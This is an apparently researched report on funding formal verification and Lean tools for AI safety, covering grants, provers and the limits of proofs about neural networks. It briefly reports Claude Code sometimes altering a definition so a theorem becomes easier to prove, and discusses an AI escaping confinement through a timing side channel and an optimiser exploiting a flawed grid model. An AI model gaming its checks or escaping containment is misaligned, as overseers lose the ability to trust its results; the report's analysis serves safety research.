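A mathematician seeking money through Manifund, a site where donors pledge to support small projects, proposes to build some of the groundwork by formalizing existing safety theory, including work by MIRI, LawZero (Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit), and the researchers John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy. He would write the definitions and theorem statements himself, add small theorems to test that the definitions behave as they should, and leave most of the proofs to AI. Comparator would then check that the AI had proved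 the statements he wrote.

His practical reason for keeping AI away from the definitions is that he has seen Claude Code occasionally change one to make a theorem easier to prove. Comparator catches such a change only if a person wrote the definitions in the challenge file. He also suggests testing how well people can spot a deliberately misleading formalization, and the results would be useful well beyond safety theory.

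The proposal asks for between $7,000 and $30,000. It was still collecting pledges and had not produced any formalizations. Its author thinks that theoretical safety research lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs, and that nobody has a good mathematical definition of a "safe" AI system.

Resolution, a new nonprofit that launched as Sequent, hopes to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million for theoretical AI safety research, more than all the gifts of known size to Lean and AI for mathematics combined. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and researchers from Timaeus, which studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They argue that AI labs' methods mostly react to problems and give no principled reason to expect a model that behaves well in tests to behave well elsewhere. They also argue that theory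 makes research easier to automate, because a proof can screen out false progress that an experiment would miss.

One of Resolution's goals is an asymptotic guarantee, a theorem that a way of training AI reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough training time and data. Such theorems exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not intend to prove them for neural networks. Instead, it plans to make assumptions about the training process, prove guarantees that hold under them, and then make real training match the assumptions as closely as possible.

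Debate shows why a proof's assumptions matter. In this proposal, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that honest arguments win. Someone might prove that honesty is the best strategy when both systems play perfectly, but the founders point out that this would be useless if practical training never got the systems to play that well.

Resolution's launch post contains plans but no theorems yet, and its founders expect AI to produce informal mathematics, at least in the near term. They describe their future theories as "toy", so even a formal proof would always benefit from another experiment. They worry more about faithfulness than validity. They suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they don't think AI systems do it as well as the best people. Lean would therefore help them only once they had something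 worth formalizing.

### Limits on a neural network's outputs

As TorchLean shows, theorems can also concern a finished network. The usual guarantee, that an image classifier's answer survives tiny changes to the image, looks like this in Lean for an image `x₀` that the network recognizes as a cat:

```
∀ x, dist x x₀ ≤ 0.01 → score cat x > score dog x
```

Here `dist` is the largest change to any pixel. Research on this began after Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small to see in an image could make even very accurate networks give the wrong answer (Cordeiro et al., 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*).

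LeanDojo's *Why Verification Matters* lists what this specification depends on: the region of inputs, the trained numbers inside the network, the format in which the computer stores them, and the property itself. If a company trains the network further, the numbers change and the network needs a new proof. Cordeiro et al. also complain that the people who verify a network often use a different statement of the goal from the one used in training. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* takes an approach related to TorchLean's, in which software, rather than a person, writes the program for the graphics processor.

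Network size is a harder obstacle to overcome. In many networks, each neuron is either on or off for a given input. Within one on-off pattern, the network is a simple formula that is easy to analyse, but 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verifiers therefore use approximate limits, which become too loose to be useful in large networks. Language models have millions of neurons, as well as more complicated parts. Better AI provers may find cleverer arguments, but a short proof exists only if the network has regular structure that the proof can use, and nobody knows how much of a language model has such structure.

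Suppose the size problem went away. There would still be the question of what to prove. A change of 0.01 in each pixel is a sensible region for images because nobody can see the difference. Text has no equivalent, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. One could demand good behaviour on every possible prompt, of which there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ if a prompt has a thousand words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000. The requirement might then look like this:

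```
∀ prompt, ¬ harmful (chatbot prompt)
```

Lean needs a definition of `harmful`, and nobody can write one. Proofs about perception systems have the same problem. A car's camera software should report a pedestrian whenever one is present, but no formula defines which arrangements of pixels show one.

Developers could define `harmful` as whatever a second neural network flags. But then they could get the guarantee more easily by running that network on every answer and blocking those it flags. It is almost trivial to prove that no flagged answer gets out of such a system, whatever the chatbot does. The remaining difficulty is the second network's accuracy, since it will miss some harmful answers and block some harmless ones. Cedar's gateway similarly checks each action outside the model, but its rules are explicit.

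Proofs about neural networks themselves are most useful when the network is small and its inputs and outputs are physical quantities. The neural controllers that George and colleagues tested with TorchLean are an example, since engineers can define a machine's stability in numbers.

### The effects of an AI's actions

Most people worried about AI care about its effects on the world. Formal verification of those effects would normally need a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) finds that AI makes these hard to supply.

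A warehouse robot shows what this involves. Suppose it moves at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and slows down at rate *b*, and that a person can walk towards it at speed *w*. It will stop before it reaches the person if the gap between them when it notices them is greater than

*vt* + *v*²/2*b* + *w*(*t* + *v*/*b*).

The first two terms are how far the robot travels while reacting and braking, and the last is how far the person walks in that time. If the robot moves at 2 metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the gap has to be more than 1 + 1 + 2.4 = 4.4 metres. Lean could check a proof that a robot obeying this rule never hits anyone while it is moving.

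If the floor is wet and the brakes work half as well, the robot needs 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 metres. A robot that relies on the old figure may then hit someone, although the theorem is still true. Engineers can assume weaker brakes and a faster walker, but the robot must then move more slowly. They also have to assume that the robot's camera detects people, because they lack the definition of a pedestrian needed to prove it.

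For an AI that advises patients, writes news or negotiates contracts, there is no equation to start a proof from. In a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, Andrew Dickson argued more generally that nobody has an adequate formal model of human values, people or the physical world. Proofs are about symbols, and somebody has to show that the symbols describe reality. The problem exists even in business software. Mike Dodds of Galois, a company that sells formal methods, titled an essay on the subject *Specifications Don't Exist*.

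One of the two main replies from supporters of guaranteed-safe AI is to choose problems of limited scope. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* targets secure software and hardware, critical infrastructure, and AI that supports decisions or controls equipment in fields that require numerical assurances of safety. Omohundro, a long-standing advocate of provably safe systems, proposes modelling systems in tools like Lean and designing them so that a stated class of adversary provably cannot break stated criteria, such as keeping a key secret. The US government's Idaho National Laboratory based a workshop on a similar idea. Its *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) suggests that formal methods, which are predictable, could put guaranteed boundaries around unpredictable modern AI.

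This reply works well for the cases it covers. An AI can design a chip or a power grid schedule by any method, and people use the result only if it comes with a proof that it meets the requirements. But the reply leaves out most of what the objection was about. A general-purpose assistant is useful because it can handle almost any request, and each limit that makes it easier to verify also reduces the range of requests it can handle.

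A proof about the grid schedule covers only the schedule, so it guarantees safety only if the AI has no other way to affect the world. The software and hardware around the AI must enforce that limit, and proofs work best on those systems.

The other reply is that a guarantee can be probabilistic. By Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, an AI that takes a thousand steps has a 99% chance of remaining safe if the model is wrong at most about once in 100,000 steps. Establishing that error rate by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 independent trials without a single error, and the trials would have to resemble real use. The guarantee would then depend on testing, which the approach was meant to improve on.

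A capable AI could also make the model's errors more frequent. Suppose the model of the power grid slightly underestimates how hot one cable gets on sunny days. An AI that looks for the cheapest schedule the model permits will tend to send more power through it, because the model overstates how much power the cable can carry. The error rate measured on schedules written by people would then be much lower than the rate on schedules written by the AI. A model that allows for a range of temperatures reduces this danger if the true temperature is within that range.

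Operators would therefore have to keep checking that the world still matches the model, and fall back on something simpler when it doesn't. The US standards agency NIST (2026) gave similar advice on different grounds. It published a proof, which extends the logician Kurt Gödel's reasoning to AI, to support monitoring AI systems continuously and updating their defences. Such a result doesn't rule out proving that a particular gateway never lets a payment through without approval.

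Neither reply addresses human values. Even if an AI had a flawless model of the economy and could predict exactly who would gain and who would lose from closing a factory, people would still disagree about whether to close it. A specification can record such a decision once someone with the authority has made it.

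## How much difference does donors' money make?

A donor can pay for excellent work and still change very little if somebody else would have done it a few months later. Such a grant has low additionality. For example, a grant for a tool that Google was about to release has almost no additionality.

To meet the AI for Math Fund's test for additionality, a project must be "less likely to happen in a business-as-usual scenario", in Renaissance Philanthropy's words. Taken literally, this is easy. A project with a 90% chance of going ahead anyway passes if the grant raises the chance to 95%. The test also applies to the project, not its result. A university team that couldn't build a prover without a grant would pass even if a company built a better one the same year. The fund's other condition, that no single lab be likely to do the work, is a better test because it takes rivals into account.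 The British agency ARIA sets a higher bar, according to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, choosing programmes whose goals are "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention".

No one can observe what would have happened without the gift, so the best available evidence is what happened before it and what other potential funders chose to do.

### Shared tools that no company had built

Lean made substantial progress before the Lean FRO existed. According to the Lean FRO, Lean users finished the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a formal check of a difficult new proof by the mathematician Peter Scholze, in July 2021. In July 2023, the month the FRO opened, they finished moving Mathlib to Lean 4, the current version.

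Lean would probably have survived without the gifts, though it would be slower and clumsier. When de Moura told the Simons Foundation that it would be "impossible to run" without the money, he was talking about the FRO, not Lean itself.

The dates of company gifts allow a rough guess at how long that would have lasted. The first known gift from a company came from Harmonic in February 2026, and the first large one came from Amazon that July, three years after the FRO opened. An estimate of three years could be too long, since companies may have held back because philanthropists were already paying, or too short, since Amazon might not have wanted Lean without the improvements that donors had paid for.

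Companies that depend on Lean have a weak incentive to support it, because Lean is free and an improvement that one company pays for helps its competitors just as much. Harmonic's $300,000 gift equalled 0.25% of the $120 million funding round it had announced three months earlier. De Moura says a start-up founder seems to contact the FRO every week, so there are plenty of users who could each leave the funding to others.

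Companies' incentives to contribute to shared tools have begun to change. In August 2025 Google DeepMind set up Formal Conjectures, a public catalogue of open mathematical problems stated in Lean. Kim (2026) reports in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* that the start-up &Truth is building on Lean and on CSLib, a library for computer science, and plans to release its own foundational libraries as open source. If companies keep doing this, a gift of $5 million to shared tools will make less difference in 2027 than it did in 2023.

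### Provers that companies would build anyway

Companies want better provers, and investors are eager to pay for them. The table covers four start-ups that build on Lean.

| Company | Money raised | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | $120 million (November 2025), $100 million (July 2025) and an earlier $75 million | A prover for mathematics, with coding and chip design as further uses |
| Axiom | $200 million (March 2026), $64 million (October 2025) | An "AI mathematician", and checks on AI-written code |
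| Pramaana Labs | $27 million (June 2026) | AI answers that it releases only with a proof, starting in fields such as tax and medical diagnosis |
| Math, Inc. | $15 million (March 2026) | Autoformalization, for mathematics and for software that must not fail |

The figures for Harmonic's rounds come from SiliconANGLE (2025). The chipmaker Nvidia joined the latest round in January, according to Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* (2026). Investors valued Axiom at $300 million in its first round, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025), and at $1.6 billion five months later. The figure for Math, Inc. is the least reliable because it comes from an investor database, VCBacked's *Math*, that does not list Hack VC among the investors. Hack VC has published its reasons for investing but not the amount.

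The four have raised about $600 million in total, $526 million of it in the twelve months to June 2026. Donors have committed a little under $80 million to Lean and AI for mathematics over five years. Gerko and XTX have given about $51 million in total, less than Axiom raised in its first round. Axiom's second round would pay for more than 300 grants of the size the AI for Math Fund awarded in 2025.

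The comparison overstates donors' contribution because it leaves out Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models now write the longest proofs and whose spending on theorem proving is not public. A grant to build a stronger prover is therefore a small addition to a very large effort, and probably only a few per cent of what it achieves would not have happened without it.

Donors' money makes some difference, because companies keep much of what they build private. In *Why We Invested in Math Inc*, Dahme justifies the investment partly by saying that each run of the company's prover adds to a "proprietary corpus", which makes the next version stronger. Open provers and datasets serve people who can't pay for commercial ones or who need to see how their tools work. Dahme also says that the company's staff include the main maintainers of the leading open-source tools for Lean agents. Donors considering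 funding such tools should find out who already pays the maintainers.

Private money has also moved into verified software. Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter about guaranteed-safe AI, predicted in 2025 that most of the mathematics start-ups would turn to software the following year. When Axiom announced in March 2026 that it had raised $200 million, it presented the money as a way to make AI-written code safe (SiliconANGLE, *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe*, 2026).

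Pramaana is seeking customers in cybersecurity, financial compliance, tax and medicine, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026). So donors can no longer assume that verifying ordinary software depends on charity.

Dougherty also warned that this investment will not improve AI security by default, and that people have to apply the new tools to real problems in AI security and safety. The companies' incentives support his warning. They will prove what customers pay for, and Dahme concedes that no general rule requires anyone to verify AI-generated systems. He says his firm's central bet is that verification will become the norm. Some investors are interested in safety. *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) reports that Tallinn's fund helped Sequent, a London start-up, raise $2.2 million to prove that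 software obeys its safety rules. (Sequent is not the nonprofit Resolution, which launched under the same name.) Axiom's latest round was about ninety times as large as Sequent's.

### The grant that ARIA cancelled

ARIA has faced a choice between funding tools and funding provers. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed, originally had separate parts for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. The machine-learning money was meant to create a specialized AI organization whose systems would be expert at using the programme's tools.

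In June 2025 ARIA invited bids for a single grant of £18 million. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) required the winner to be a nonprofit based in Britain with at least £3.6 million promised from elsewhere. The winner also needed excellent security, because careless handling of the technology could harm outsiders. ARIA asked bidders to predict their progress while "accounting for generic AI capabilities improvements", which was a useful way to ask how much the grant would add to what would happen anyway.

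ARIA stopped the competition shortly before the 1 October deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls telling colleagues that he would more likely than not choose nobody. The last four or five leading models had all exceeded his expectations, and he now expected many of the abilities he wanted to arrive "soon by default". One colleague suggested stopping immediately, and ARIA's chief executive agreed.

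The £18 million went to the tools instead. Ammann, who took over the programme from Dalrymple, describes the plan in a revised thesis of May 2026. ARIA is paying for a common language for modelling very different systems, a store of proofs that many AI agents can work on at once, and ways for people to review specifications. All the tooling is open-source or under a permissive licence by default. Ammann expects other people to build the most important applications after the programme ends in 2027.

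This is unusually good evidence that specialized provers have low additionality. ARIA had the money, had spent months preparing to give it away, and had good reason to believe in its plan. Later results are consistent with its forecast, notably the Nexus experiment, in which a general model managed without a specialist prover, and Claude's verification of open-source libraries. But ARIA wanted AI that could reason about power grids and supply chains in a new modelling language, and neither result tests that. Models can learn from millions of lines of existing Lean code, whereas a new language starts with almost no examples.

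Dougherty found the explanation puzzling. He thought it roughly true that Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini would acquire the skills as a side effect of their general progress, but he was surprised that Dalrymple's team had not expected this when it drew up the plan, since Dalrymple had already seemed to him to take rapid progress seriously. He speculated that the team was instead deterred by the difficulty of giving good incentives to an organization that receives millions of pounds at its founding, though he thought ARIA should have foreseen that problem too.

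If he is right about the motive, ARIA's decision is weaker evidence about additionality than it seems. Dalrymple's account is still plausible, because someone who expects fast progress can still be surprised by how fast it is. Dougherty also knew of at least one promising venture that began in the hope of winning the grant, and he didn't expect its founders to give up. The money may therefore have made some difference even though ARIA never paid it out.

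ARIA later dropped another planned competition, for physical applications such as energy systems, for a different reason. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI than as a general-purpose chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but they did make it available. This reduced the competition's expected benefit, whether or not anyone else would have done the work.

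### A formula for the net effect

Additionality alone doesn't show whether a grant is good for safety, because the same tool can also make AI more capable. A simple formula keeps the two effects apart:

```
net effect = (safety benefit × its additionality)
           − (capability harm × its additionality)
```

The finished tool's benefit and harm don't depend on who pays for it. The grant's additionality, meaning the share of an effect that would not have happened without it, has to be estimated separately for each, because safety researchers and AI companies might have had to wait different lengths of time for a substitute. Suppose a tool is useful at a steady rate over five years. If its users would otherwise have waited three years for something as good, the grant's additionality for them is 60%. If they would have waited three months, it is 5%.

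This example compares two grants of equal size, one for infrastructure (a faster Lean and more definitions in Mathlib) and one for a better prover. **All the numbers below are invented**, in arbitrary units, to show how the formula behaves.

| Grant | Assumed wait without it | Safety benefit × additionality | Capability harm × additionality | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Safety researchers 3 years, companies 1 year | 5 × 60% = 3 | 10 × 20% = 2 | +1 |
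| Infrastructure | Everyone 3 years | 5 × 60% = 3 | 10 × 60% = 6 | −3 |
| Prover | Everyone 3 months | 10 × 5% = 0.5 | 20 × 5% = 1 | −0.5 |
| Prover | Safety researchers 9 months, companies 3 months | 10 × 15% = 1.5 | 20 × 5% = 1 | +0.5 |

The infrastructure grant does as much harm as good if companies would have waited eighteen months, and more harm than good if they would have waited longer. The effect of the prover grant depends on whether safety researchers could have used the companies' provers. If those are closed or expensive, and researchers would have waited more than six months for an open one, the grant does more good than harm.

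When everyone would have waited equally long, additionality changes the size of a grant's effect but not whether it helps or harms. The prover grant in the third row does slight harm because it only slightly changes when everyone gets a prover. At 50% additionality, it would do ten times as much harm. A fund that picks projects for their additionality without asking whether the benefit exceeds the harm can therefore do more damage than if its grants had made no difference.

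People also disagree about whether the second term is a harm. Donors such as Harmonic and Amazon see it as another benefit, so every successful grant looks good to them. Someone who expects powerful AI to be dangerous might set it far higher than the value in the table. The formula can't resolve this disagreement, so two people who agree on every fact about Lean could still disagree about a gift to it.

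### When company provers need the same tools

The best argument for funding infrastructure such as Mathlib is that nobody else would have built it. But in that case, the companies that train on it would have gone without it too, so a donor who takes full credit for helping safety researchers must also accept some of the blame for helping those companies.

Companies use Mathlib. When Math, Inc. (2026) announced its sphere-packing proofs, it thanked Mathlib's maintainers, much as DeepMind had done after AlphaProof. Auguste Poiroux, a researcher at the company, told Scientific American that in many areas of mathematics "the building blocks are still missing in Lean", so his team could not yet formalize proofs there. Each definition that donors pay someone to add to Mathlib could fill one of those gaps.

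The infrastructure grant avoids this problem only if companies could have found a substitute sooner than safety researchers could. That seems likely for a company with $200 million. Amazon could have developed its own version of Lean, and Axiom translated the Stacks Project without waiting for Mathlib to cover it. A safety researcher with a small grant could do neither. AlphaProof succeeded only a year after the FRO opened, so it owed more to the volunteers who had built Mathlib than to the FRO's donors.

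This argument has become stronger. In 2023 AI could not write large libraries, and companies might have waited years for better definitions. Now AI systems can write their own, and the delay may be only weeks. Safety researchers' wait has also shortened, but by less, because companies keep some of their libraries private.

ARIA's change of plan shows how much can depend on these guesses. The organization it meant to fund would have guarded its models and ideas closely. Dalrymple said the toolkit that replaced it would be open, so that leading AI companies "can use it to advance formal reasoning capabilities". He said both sides would benefit, because models that are better at proofs would make the toolkit more useful.

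He also suggested that the toolkit's examples could be "invaluable" to those companies as training tasks, which is hard to reconcile with his reason for cancelling the grant. If the companies would have reached the same abilities anyway, the toolkit adds little to them and does little harm. If it is invaluable, it speeds them up, and ARIA should count that against it. The first case seems more likely, since companies can already train on verified software and open mathematical problems. A donor who is unsure can ask the companies whether they would pay for the tool themselves, and whether they would share it if they did.

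## Which grants are most likely to serve safety?

Even when a grant funds a tool that nobody else would have built, people who work on safety may never use it. Quinn Dougherty and Geoffrey Irving, who both know Lean and AI safety well, differ on how donors should deal with that risk.

### Two views from within AI safety

In his newsletter, *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2026), Dougherty extended his earlier warning about venture capital to AI-written verified code in general, a field that had grown too large for him to cover. He tells readers to assume by default that none of the progress will reach AI security, in the hope that somebody will prove him wrong.

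In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, Dougherty rejects the aim of proving that an AI is "correct". One reason is a 2024 study by Jason Gross and colleagues, which looked for short proofs about how well very small neural networks do a toy task. The computation required grew almost with the cube of the network's width, which is the number of values it uses to represent each word. A proof for a network a hundred times as wide would therefore need nearly a million times as much computation. Dougherty considers this study the last real chance to verify neural networks directly before AI becomes dangerous, and he thinks its result was negative.

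Dougherty would rather see proofs about ordinary infrastructure. A researcher whose plan for surviving advanced AI relied heavily on SSH, the program administrators use to log in to distant computers, once asked him to make sure it wasn't broken. Dougherty also favours confining an AI so that it can affect the outside world only by sending out code along with a proof that the code meets a specification people have written. He concedes that a superintelligence could probably escape through a side channel, such as a signal hidden in how long a calculation takes, but he is betting that AI will become extremely good at proofs before it can do that. He treats proof as one imperfect layer of defence among several, and took "guaranteed-safe AI" out of his newsletter's name partly because "guarantee" suggests something stronger.

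Irving, whom 80,000 Hours introduces as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, is more optimistic about general tools. He argues that donors should fund Lean's central infrastructure as well as showpiece projects, because it would help both alignment groups and people working on defensive security. He wants to use verification to protect the software that safety work depends on, as Dougherty does, and to formalize mathematical results about alignment, such as theorems about debate, which draw on complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem needs). Resolution's launch post, *Sequent*, also gives alignment groups a reason to care about security, since AI companies may refuse to share their best models with outside researchers whose computers are poorly protected.

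Both men want proofs about ordinary software, and neither expects a proof that a large neural network is safe. They would disagree about the value of a Lean library of complexity theory, which could help Irving's colleagues but would do nothing for SSH. If Irving is right, people working on safety will adopt a good general tool without a donor's help, but Dougherty thinks somebody has to pay for its use as well as its development.

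Claude's proofs about 123 open-source libraries give some support to each view. General progress in AI made the project possible, although the proofs were in Rocq, not Lean. But the project happened because Anthropic and the start-up Theorem chose security as the target. Jason Gross, whose earlier study had turned Dougherty away from proofs about neural networks, worked on it.

Mathematicians have also begun to mention safety. In October 2026, thirty-two of them from universities, government and industry met at Harvard for two days. One of the ten main recommendations in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) is that academia, industry and government build lasting partnerships to advance discovery, human understanding and AI safety. The recommendation doesn't include a specific project, but it would have the mathematics community guide the partnerships.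 Their guidance would be more useful for building a library of definitions than for choosing which security software to verify, since few mathematicians know what attackers are likely to target.

Another of the ten, more useful to a donor, calls for subject experts to guide the building and maintenance of reusable formal libraries. Harvard CMSA also wants universities to count formalization and open-source maintenance when they hire and promote people. If they did, more mathematicians could review Mathlib contributions as part of their jobs. Gerko's gift now pays reviewers for this work.

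### Six questions about a grant

These arguments, together with the record of what Lean has and hasn't guaranteed, suggest six questions.

1. Does the project improve checking, or only proving? Companies are already building better provers. A better checker lets people accept work from an AI they don't trust, although a faster one also lets companies check more attempts during training.
2. Does it help people write specifications and test them? Most of the failures in verified software came from requirements that were too weak or covered too little, and a stronger prover doesn't fix those.
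3. Does it cover software as well as pure mathematics? Dougherty would add that it should be software people run. He likes CSLib, the Lean library for computer science, but doubts that most working programs look much like the algorithms in an undergraduate course.
4. Who will use it? A tool that a few engineers use on an encryption library could do more for safety than one that a thousand number theorists use.
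5. Are the results open? Small safety groups can't pay for private tools, but open results also help the largest AI companies.
6. Will developers use it to train or test general models? If so, the subject matters a great deal, because companies improve what they can measure.

The last question doesn't always count against a grant. In his newsletter, Dougherty strongly endorses an article by Kathleen Fisher and Gopal Sarma, which he reads as a call to build tests and training tasks now so that the next models improve faster at defending software than at other things. He also praises VeriSoftBench, a set of 500 theorem-proving tasks from 23 real software projects, including compilers and smart contracts. Most tests of AI in Lean draw on Mathlib, and he thinks its peculiarities shape too much of what people believe these models can do.

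Openness doesn't separate one AI for Math grant from another, because the fund requires it of every recipient. The other five questions do.

### Seven grants compared

Renaissance Philanthropy lists the fund's 2025 winners by title, so the ratings below are based on what each title implies and how such tools usually work. The exception is the LMFDB project, which MIT News' *MIT affiliates win AI for Math grants to accelerate mathematical discovery* describes in detail. The last column is a judgement, and examining the finished tools could change it.

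| Grant | Specifications or checking | Software | Likely users | Training data or benchmark | Value to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Language Models for Lattice-Theoretic Reasoning of Reactive Programs | Some help with both | Yes | Verification researchers | Possibly | High |
| Document-Level Autoformalization | Specifications | Only if someone tries it on technical documents | Mathematicians, perhaps engineers | Yes | Medium |
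| GNN-SMT | Finds counterexamples | Yes | Users of automatic verifiers | Little | Medium |
| Copilots for Isabelle | Mainly proving | Yes | Mathematicians and verification engineers | Little | Medium |
| Domain Specific Documentation for Mathlib | Indirect | Depends on the domain | Mathematicians and AI agents | Yes | Low to medium |
| Link between LMFDB and Mathlib | Definitions in number theory | No | Number theorists and AI agents | Yes | Low |
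| Mathbench | No | No | AI developers | Yes | Low |

A reactive program runs indefinitely and responds to events, like a lift controller or the gateway that checks an AI agent's payments. Its specification has to cover whole histories. Suppose a company wants no payment to go out without earlier approval. A first draft might be:

```
∀ t, paid t → ∃ s, s < t ∧ approved s
```

This means that if the agent pays at time `t`, somebody gave an approval at an earlier time `s`. A single approval would satisfy this condition for every later payment, so the specification has to link each approval to a particular payment.

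Lattice theory, the study of a certain kind of ordered collection, gives a standard way to prove such properties. The collection here is all the sets of states a program could be in, ordered by which sets contain which. To show that a program never reaches a bad state, one finds a set that contains the starting state, contains no bad state, and cannot lose the program at any step. For the agent that split a $25,000 invoice, a suitable set is every state in which the running total is below $10,000. The total starts at 0, so the only thing left to prove is that each step keeps it there:

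```
∀ total p, total < 10000 → allowed total p → total + p < 10000
```

If the gateway allows a payment `p` only when the new total stays under the limit, the proof takes one line. In a large program, the hard part is finding the right set. A language model can safely suggest candidates, because a proof assistant will reject any that don't work. Of the titles on the list, this one is closest to what Dougherty asks for.

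Document-level autoformalization means translating a whole document, including the definitions its theorems rely on, instead of one statement at a time. Microsoft's engineers and their AI agents did this when they turned the public standard for ML-KEM into Lean. A tool developed on mathematics papers might work poorly on a standard that mixes prose, tables and pseudocode. The tool would also give AI companies a large new supply of formal statements to train on, whether or not any engineer used it.

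An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together. Amazon's Cedar Analysis uses one to find rules that can never apply. "GNN" usually stands for graph neural network, which is suited to data made of points and connections, a natural form for a formula. The network would presumably help the solver choose what to try next.

Solvers matter for software because popular verification languages such as Dafny depend on them. When Bursuc and colleagues tested language models in 2025, the models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny and 27% of those in Lean. The tasks differed, so the gap doesn't measure the value of a solver precisely, and newer models are much better at Lean. A solver can also return a counterexample, a specific case that breaks the requirement, which helps people see what is wrong with a specification. But Dougherty points out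 that a solver sometimes runs on without an answer, and the user can't tell whether the requirement is false or merely hard to prove. He saw almost no use of solvers among companies combining AI and verification in 2025, so this grant may support work they were neglecting.

Isabelle is an older proof assistant than Lean, and Lean's donors have mostly ignored it. Engineers used it to verify seL4, a small operating-system kernel for systems that need strong security. Dougherty's newsletter describes muInference, a project that runs an AI model inside a minimal compartment on seL4, and he has used it in a network simulation. An assistant that made Isabelle proofs easier to write could help people maintain and extend that kind of system. But the grant may well produce a tool for mathematicians, and any benefit to seL4 would then be accidental.

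How much better Mathlib documentation would help safety depends almost entirely on the area of mathematics it covers. Clearer documentation of probability would help people prove upper bounds on the chance of failure, which guaranteed-safe AI requires. Clearer documentation of algebraic geometry has no obvious safety benefit.

The LMFDB project has a more definite plan. LMFDB holds more than a billion statements, far more than Mathlib. David Roe and Andrew Sutherland of MIT, with Chris Birkbeck of the University of East Anglia, will make these statements available inside Mathlib as assertions that nobody has yet formally proved, and will write exact definitions of the data. A person or an AI agent can then search the database for useful facts and formalize only those that the finished proof needs. Roe expects this to help because a prover considers vastly more facts during a search than it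 uses in the proof.

Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows why such facts matter. One step depends on knowing that a particular curve, X₀(15), has only finitely many points whose coordinates are fractions, and that none of them is of a certain kind. Computer algebra programs verify this easily, but nobody could realistically prove it by hand. Storing the answers also avoids repeating LMFDB's calculations, which have taken thousands of processor-years. This helps number theorists and AI systems that do number theory, but it doesn't help anyone specify or check the behaviour of a program.

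Judging by its name, Mathbench is a test of mathematical ability. Good tests help people, including those worried about AI, learn what it can do. But developers use them mainly to raise the next model's scores, so judged by these questions, Mathbench is the grant most likely to advance capabilities without helping safety.

### The balance of the portfolio

The published list has 28 titles for the 29 awards. Nine concern ways to find proofs, such as tactics, proof search and automatic provers. Five concern datasets, databases of proofs or benchmarks. One, the project on reactive programs, is clearly about software. The other thirteen are a mix of translation, documentation, teaching and speculative projects, and some of their titles (Vellum, DEEPER) don't make the subject clear. No title mentions safety, security or specifications.

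On a generous reading, six projects could help with safety. Four are on reactive programs, document-level translation, SMT solvers and Isabelle. LeanAide could help if it translates technical requirements as well as mathematics, and "Leaning and Rocq'ing" could help because Claude used the Rocq proof assistant for the open-source libraries. At the average grant size, the six projects would account for about $3.7 million of the $18 million. This is a rough guess at how much funding could benefit safety, and probably much less goes to projects intended to do so.

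The fund's purpose is to speed up mathematics, so this is not a criticism of it on its own terms. But its launch announcement invited proposals for the "synthesis of verifiable code", and that aim is almost absent from the five headings Renaissance Philanthropy uses to describe the winners: datasets, interaction between mathematicians and provers, core functionality, field building and ambitious long shots.

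The list also includes no grant clearly devoted to the mathematics of alignment, Irving's other use for Lean. Such work can be cheap. *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a Manifund proposal to formalize existing safety theory, seeks at most about a twentieth of the fund's average grant. One of the fund's seed grants would easily cover it, and a project that uses AI to prove theorems might meet the fund's conditions.

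### Calls that name safety as the aim

ARIA's "opportunity seeds" are similar in size to AI for Math grants but have a different purpose. ARIA is funding fifteen of them outside its larger programmes, with budgets of up to £500,000 each, under the heading Dalrymple set out in *Mathematics for Safe AI*.

Two of the seeds, FV-Spec and SFBench, are closely related to Mathbench. Mike Dodds and Ledah Casburn of Galois hold the grant for FV-Spec, a large benchmark for the formal verification of software. Jason Gross holds the grant for SFBench, with Theorem and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their users. Two more seeds concern verification of hardware for AI safety and of constraint programming, a method computers use to solve scheduling and similar problems.

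Most of the others do not involve proof assistants. Some support theories of alignment, including those of Vanessa Kosoy and of Timaeus, whose researchers helped to found Resolution. Others support work on describing the world. Joar Skalse, who co-wrote "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", is studying whether language models can write very large expert systems, which are collections of explicit logical rules. Researchers at Oxford are working on AI that writes probabilistic programs, which can represent uncertainty about how something behaves. ARIA therefore funds work on the world model, which Lean's donors barely fund.

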